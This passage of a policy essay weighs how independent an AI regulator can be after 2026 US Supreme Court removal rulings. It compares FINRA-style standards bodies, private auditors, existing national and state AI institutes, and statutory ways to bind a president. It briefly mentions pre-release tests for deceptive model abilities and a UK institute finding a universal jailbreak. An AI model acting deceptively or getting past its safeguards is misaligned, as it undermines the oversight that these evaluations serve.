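Even if the philosophical objections are weak, they can have political consequences when many voters accept them. In *Reversing delegation*, Thatcher (2022) describes complaints about "the rise of the unelected" and episodes of backlash that aim to restore older institutions. Critics can correctly point out that independent regulators make choices with winners and losers.

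The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the United States shows how strong insulation from politics can fail. Congress created it after the 2008 crisis with a single director and funding from the Federal Reserve, so that legislators could not cut its budget each year. Tucker considers it an example of excessive delegation, because its goals are vague and one person holds too much power. After its director left in 2017, President Trump put his own budget director, Mick Mulvaney, in charge, and Mulvaney requested no new money for the next quarter. In February 2025 another acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work and again declined funds. The funding arrangement that protected the bureau from Congress also let a hostile director cut its budget without a vote. A committee with staggered terms would have been harder to take over, though Trump still dismissed a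 member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has that structure.

The Conservatives opposed the Bank of England's independence in 1997 but accepted it by 2000, when inflation was low and the change looked successful. An AI agency could not win over its opponents in the same way, because a period without a catastrophe would be little evidence that the agency had worked.

The Bank of England had also built up a public record before it gained the power to set interest rates. It began publishing a regular inflation report in 1993, and from 1994 the government published minutes of the meetings at which the governor advised the chancellor, so anyone could see when a chancellor ignored the advice. In May 1995 Kenneth Clarke refused to raise rates as the governor wanted. Clarke turned out to be largely right, so the published record did not always favour the experts.

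An AI agency could start the same way, by publishing its advice on each major model and requiring ministers to answer before release. After a few years, legislators could decide whether to give it the power to block. They would have a record of how well its judgements about security flaws and dangerous capabilities had held up, but hardly any evidence about catastrophes. If the danger is as close as many supporters of an agency believe, the power to block may matter most during those few years.

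## AI oversight bodies and how independent the law lets them be

In the United States, an agency probably can no longer have both the power to block an AI model and leaders whom the president cannot dismiss. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, but that a Federal Reserve governor he had tried to fire could keep her job while she sued him.

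### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and Congress let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of these failings, and told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and precedent supported her, because in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court had ruled for an FTC commissioner whom President Franklin Roosevelt had fired.

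The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled that precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who needs other officials to help carry out the laws and can answer for those officials only if he can remove them. The First Congress accepted in 1789 that the president could remove department heads without the Senate's approval, and a 1926 case about a postmaster confirmed this power.

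In 1935 the justices had avoided this conclusion by deciding that the FTC exercised no executive power. Roberts replied that it plainly does. The agency writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues for penalties that have reached billions of dollars. An AI agency that licensed models, fined developers or ordered a product offline would use much the same powers.

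Roberts also argued against insulation in general, saying that officials whom the president cannot fire are still subject to politics because they come to depend more on Congress, and that voters lose track of whom to blame. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history gives this some support, since a senator who threatened its budget in 1998 got much of what he wanted. But voters can blame a president only for harm they can see, and an AI disaster might come after he has left office.

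Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution's framers valued stability and impartiality as well as loyalty to the president, and that presidents already influence such agencies by choosing the chair and shaping the budget. She called the ruling a "bait and switch" because Congress had for ninety years given agencies great power on the understanding that the president would not fully control them, and the president now gets that power. She listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies the ruling exposes, so Trump's dismissal of Christopher Hanson would now be very hard to challenge.

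Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with Roberts but shared part of this worry. Congress had also given independent agencies power to make rules and judge disputes, and the president can now direct how they use it. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that Gorsuch wants the courts to return those powers to Congress and to themselves. Even if the president could fire the head of an AI agency, judges who agreed with Gorsuch might therefore strike down a general duty to prevent catastrophe as too vague a grant of lawmaking power, so a duty to apply listed tests would be safer.

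Congress would gain little by putting removal protection in an AI law and hoping that a court upheld it. When the Supreme Court has found such protection unconstitutional, it has usually struck out that clause and left the agency in place. Legislators who wanted a strong agency only if it were independent could end up with a strong agency under the president's control. They could guard against this with a clause that cancelled certain powers, such as the power to exempt a model from testing, if a court struck down the protection.

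### Why the Federal Reserve is different

Lisa Cook's term as a Federal Reserve governor runs until 2038. In August 2025 a housing official accused her of lying on mortgage documents before she joined the bank, which she denies. Within a week, President Trump announced that he was firing her. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111 years.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office. Roberts again wrote the opinion, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from the FTC case. The law lets a president remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the term. Roberts held that courts can review the president's reasons, and that the cause must show real unfitness for the job. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply by a stated deadline, and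 a social media post telling her to resign did not meet that standard. The justices did not decide whether she had done anything wrong, so Trump may try again to remove her using a proper procedure.

Staying in office during the lawsuit matters a great deal for a fired commissioner. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, died before the ruling in his favor, so his heirs could receive only back pay.

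The Federal Reserve's exception rests on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became nearly worthless. Roberts wrote that to fix this, Congress had to "tie its own hands", so it created a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. The First Bank of the United States (1791) and the Second Bank (1816) had a similar structure. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the First Bank, wanted directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

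Hamilton was describing a commitment device, and much of his reasoning applies to AI. But Roberts held that Congress may keep an independent agency that follows a tradition from the founding era, not that it may create one wherever governments are tempted to break their promises. The founders left no comparable tradition for dangerous technology. Congress also probably cannot put an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve, because Roberts declined in a footnote to approve new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

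Justices on both sides criticised the exception. Sotomayor asked why fear of political interference should justify independence only for monetary policy, and noted that the Federal Reserve can also seek fines of up to $1 million a day. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that its protection, too, was unconstitutional. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the question needed a fuller case and saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Kavanaugh defended the exception partly because doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the world economy. Supporters of an AI agency could not make that argument, because removing its head's protection would hardly affect financial markets.

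### What might still be independent

Roberts left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, including ones that investigate and report to help Congress do its work. The Government Accountability Office, which investigated the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor, is one example. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. A similar AI audit office could examine developers' tests and publish its findings, and the president could not fire its director.

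The audit office could not act on its findings, however. In 1985 Congress passed a law under which a report by the GAO's head would determine automatic spending cuts. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law in 1986, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, because an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. A clause that blocked any model that failed the AI office's audit would probably fall for the same reason. The office might also need congressional committees to enforce its demands for documents, since the Court treats the power to sue as executive.

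The Court has not decided whether Congress may still protect the judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal. Congress might therefore be able to create an AI court with protected judges and require the government to seek its approval before blocking a model. This would protect developers from a president who used safety as an excuse to punish a company he disliked. It would not help if the president's officials never brought a case, which is the failure that most worries supporters of an AI agency.

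A third possibility is to protect officials below the top. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that the ruling does not directly address "inferior officers", who work under a department head, and that the Court has twice let Congress protect some of them. An AI law could protect a chief tester from being fired, require her to publish her findings and leave the decision to her boss, whom the president could fire. To release a model that failed her tests, the boss would have to go against her advice publicly. This may be the best use of what protection remains, but it could prove short-lived, because the government's lawyer did not deny at the hearing that the logic of his argument extended to inferior officers.

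Lower courts will have to work out these limits case by case. They may also have to decide whether past decisions by agencies with unlawful protection still stand, a question the law firm Paul Weiss expects companies to raise.

### American proposals in 2026

Most American proposals for an AI body came after the Court's ruling, when it was clear that a conventional independent agency would probably fail. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, had called for an independent agency in June.

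On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit new models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Industry would fund the body, and independent technical experts would sit on its board.

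Thirty days is enough for automated tests and for experts to try to get past a model's safeguards, but too short for a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported. A review tied to release would also miss any model that a company used only internally, for example to help build its successor.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards. According to Claims Journal, which carried the report, it was meant to satisfy banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI.

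Accounts differ on who would supervise this body. In July, Bloomberg's sources said it would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. In September, Stavros Gadinis (2026) wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that it would report to a Treasury official. Bloomberg's report is firmer evidence because its sources knew the plan, but they also said it could change, so the plan may have moved supervision to the Treasury by September.

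Either way, the president could dismiss the supervisor. The SEC's statute never expressly protected its commissioners from dismissal, although courts long assumed that it did, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Sotomayor named the SEC among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset. The SEC would still have one advantage, because its members must vote and usually publish their orders, while a single Treasury official could settle a matter privately.

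FINRA is a private corporation, so the president cannot fire its board directly. But the SEC approves its rules, can change them and hears appeals against its decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the case, because a private body may not use government power without government supervision. A private AI standards body would face the same limit. If it refused to approve a model and the developer appealed, the final decision would probably be made by someone the president could dismiss.

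By August officials had circulated a draft executive order creating a self-regulatory organisation for AI, but it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". An executive order could set up a voluntary body, and the government could favour its members when buying software. Making membership compulsory would need an act of Congress, which is how FINRA's predecessor got its powers in 1938.

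Cass Sunstein proposed his AI Regulatory Commission in the same month. It would have five members, consult the defence and foreign policy departments in some cases, and report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to make it independent. The powers that would make the commission useful, such as writing rules and imposing penalties, are ones that Roberts classed as executive.

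| Proposal | Main task | Who could dismiss the people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Test models before release | The president could not fire the board directly, but could dismiss its federal supervisors |
| Treasury-backed body (July) | Vet models and set standards with industry | The same, if it followed FINRA's structure |
| Sunstein's commission (September) | Make rules, impose penalties, issue emergency orders and perhaps license models | The president, even if he had promised not to |
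| Senator Bernie Sanders's cabinet agency | Regulate AI, with a pause until the agency exists | The president |
| Senator John Thune's office | Block a model's release | The president |

The proposals also differ on funding. Hassabis wants industry to pay for staff and computing power, Sunstein is unsure whether companies should fund his commission, and the July report did not make clear how the Treasury plan would be funded.

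### The case for private standards and auditors

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks all these plans share a flaw, because each ultimately relies on an official whom the president can fire. He would build on what companies already do. Developers publish safety frameworks that list the abilities that would stop a launch. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases involving sensitive uses of AI since 2019, and one review led it to refuse to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. In the spring of 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month with unreleased models from four companies.

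AI developers lack an outsider who checks that they followed their own procedures. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to restrain its chief executive but, as Gadinis puts it, "dissolved on contact with him". Gadinis wants a written standard for developers and trained auditors to verify that each one meets it.

His model is the way international accounting standards are set. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write the standards, and they ran it themselves for 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the foundation, but it has no other say. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

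The structure has advantages for AI. A president could stop recognising the standard, but he could not rewrite it or fire its authors, and the withdrawal would be public. Developers would also know the requirements before they trained a model.

Accounting has a weaker record than this history suggests. Companies choose and pay their auditors, and Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Because private supervision had failed, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the board's two layers of protection from dismissal, in one of the rulings that led to the FTC decision.

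Private standard-setters can also give in to politicians. In the early 1990s the American accounting board planned to make companies count staff share options as an expense. Technology companies lobbied against the plan, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to stop, and the board dropped it for a decade. An AI board that wrote a standard that was expensive for companies could face similar pressure.

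False accounts also tend to be exposed when a company runs out of cash, whereas a bad safety audit might go unnoticed until a disaster. Private standards became powerful because governments required them and investors refused to buy shares without audited accounts. Insurers and large customers could insist on safety audits, but they would care most about harm to themselves. Gadinis's plan would probably improve the evidence available to everyone, but it would not by itself stop a developer willing to lose its certificate.

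### Five open questions about an industry-funded body

The Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accepts that a body like FINRA could work and raises five unresolved questions about its design. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

They compare industry funding to the credit ratings that banks bought for their own mortgage products before 2008. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. The three would therefore use money from outside the industry to pay for writing safety standards, and spend companies' money on shared testing tools. This division is sensible because writing the standards gives more influence than buying the equipment. Refusing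 all company money for this work may be too strict, though, because a levy fixed by law would avoid most of the companies' influence as well as yearly budget votes like those that ended the Office of Technology Assessment.

Unlike FINRA inspections, AI tests will produce secrets that foreign governments would want to steal. If the standards body worked too closely with the intelligence services, it could become an arm of them, but if it kept too much distance, it could leave dangerous abilities unexamined. One answer is for a secure government laboratory to run the dangerous tests while the standards body publishes only whether a model passed. Hassabis already wants national laboratories to help develop the tests. Under this arrangement, outsiders would have to trust a laboratory whose managers answer to the president.

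On legitimacy, the three expect allies to resist an American industry body as the judge of international standards, and they doubt that the public will trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Allies could run their own tests, as Britain does. Adding jobs and inequality to the mandate would be a mistake if the body is to have any independence, because its officials would then decide who gains and who loses.

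AI companies now decide which outsiders get access to a model, usually for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. A legal right of access would fix this. The shortage of experts is an argument for private oversight bodies, which can pay more than the civil service.

Models soon reach the top score on a test, test results rarely include a margin of error, and a certificate goes out of date when a developer changes the model. The body could make certificates expire after six months or after any major change, but an unreliable test would remain unreliable whoever ran it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy do not see these problems as a reason to delay, and the bank stress tests of 2009 are a reasonable precedent, because supervisors used them before perfecting them.

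### The bodies that already exist

The main American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. President Biden's administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's commerce secretary renamed it in June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements and has none of the legal protections of an independent agency. The same department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off its models in 2026, so the commerce secretary oversees both the people who test models and the people who block them. An earlier order from Trump had outlined a lighter, voluntary system for reviewing new models, according to Claims Journal.

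Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science department. Ministers removed "safety" from its name in February 2025, four months before the US government did the same with its own institute, and neither change needed a vote in the legislature. The institute nonetheless publishes findings that companies would rather keep private. According to Gadinis, it received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any topic) and published the result. This is good evidence that it is independent of the industry. Its independence from ministers is less clear, because it has no power to block a model and so has never had to refuse a release that ministers wanted. Parliament could create an independent AI regulator by ordinary law, as it did for interest rates, and no British court could strike down that law.

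The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can formally warn the office about a dangerous model, but the Commission decides what to do.

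The office's staff work under a commissioner and have no special protection. But the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds majority. The AI Office is therefore more insulated from elections than its American and British counterparts, although nobody chose this arrangement with AI in mind. It is still open to pressure. In November 2025, after complaints from industry and some governments, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months.

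Since its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the EU's highest court has limited how much discretion the Commission may delegate to bodies that the treaties do not mention. The court relaxed this limit in 2014 for the EU's financial markets regulator, but a separate EU agency free to weigh the risk of AI catastrophe against economic benefit would still be legally vulnerable. The European Central Bank avoids the problem because the treaties guarantee its independence.

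American states have also passed binding rules. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The reports go to the state's emergency services office, whose head the governor appoints, and the separately elected attorney general can sue over violations. Gadinis reports that California also registered outside inspectors in September 2026, but notes that they have no common standard to inspect against. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator, whose head the governor also appoints. Neither state requires a licence for new models.

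### What can still bind a president

If the president can dismiss an agency's head at will, a commitment has to rest on something other than that person's independence. The simplest method is for Congress to write the duty into the statute, for example by forbidding the release of a model that has not passed a named test. The agency head could not then waive the test on the president's orders, but Congress would have to keep the tests up to date.

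Voting rules can protect such a duty. The Congressional Research Service suggests minimum attendance and supermajority requirements as ways to limit a president's control. For example, a commission of five, with three members from the president's party, might need four votes to allow the release of a model that has failed a test. If the president fired the two opposition members, the remaining three could not approve the release. If the law also barred temporary members, he would have to persuade the Senate to confirm a replacement.

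The same rule would have the opposite effect if the commission needed four votes to block a model. The firings would leave it unable to block anything, and every model would go on sale. Whether dismissals strengthen or weaken the commitment therefore depends on whether a model can be sold without a decision from the commission. Keeping models off sale until they are approved is safer, but it could also delay a useful model in an emergency.

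A president can also refuse to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban, and the deadline passed without a sale. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban and extended that order for about a year, until a group of investors took over the American business. The law still had some effect, because Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores for nearly four weeks, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be penalized. An AI law could make such assurances worthless by stating that fines accumulate and that a later administration can collect them.

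Congress could also let other people sue. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, so a court would probably dismiss a suit by a citizen worried about a rare catastrophe before considering its merits. A developer that lost sales to a rival that skipped the tests would have a much better chance, if it could detect the violation.

The funding provisions of an AI law need equally careful drafting. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from outside the annual budget, so Congress may fund an AI agency for many years at once. But a hostile director can decline the money, as has happened at the bureau. In 2025 Trump also withheld about $4 billion in foreign aid until it was due to expire, and the Court let him do so in an interim order. An AI law should therefore set the amount, require the agency to spend it, and let unspent money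 carry over.

Public reports are harder to suppress if the law requires them to go to Congress and the agency's head at the same time. A duty to explain dismissals is a weaker protection. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, a department's internal watchdog. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving Congress that notice. A federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

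A president could easily make, and easily break, the public promise Sunstein suggests, to remove commissioners only for cause. A formal regulation would be somewhat stronger. In 1973 a Justice Department rule protected Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, from dismissal except for extraordinary misconduct. Nixon had him fired anyway, and a judge ruled the firing illegal because the rule was still in force. A president who wants to break a promise made by regulation must therefore legally repeal it first. The regulation would not bind the next president, who could repeal it on taking office. In the 2010 case about the auditors' board, the Supreme Court held that a president may restrain himself but cannot "choose to bind his successors by diminishing their powers".

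State governments have the most freedom, because the Court's rulings on removal concern the federal president. California's governor appoints the members of the state's Public Utilities Commission to six-year terms, but only the legislature can remove them, for stated reasons and by a two-thirds vote of each house. California could give an AI commission the same protection and let it refuse permission to sell a model in the state. Many of the leading developers have their headquarters there, and few companies would give up a market of nearly 40 million people.

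Such a state commission would be the closest American equivalent to the independent federal agency that the Supreme Court has ruled out. Congress could still override it with a national law, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The commission would also have trouble judging some of the worst dangers, because a state cannot demand classified intelligence about biological weapons or foreign hackers.
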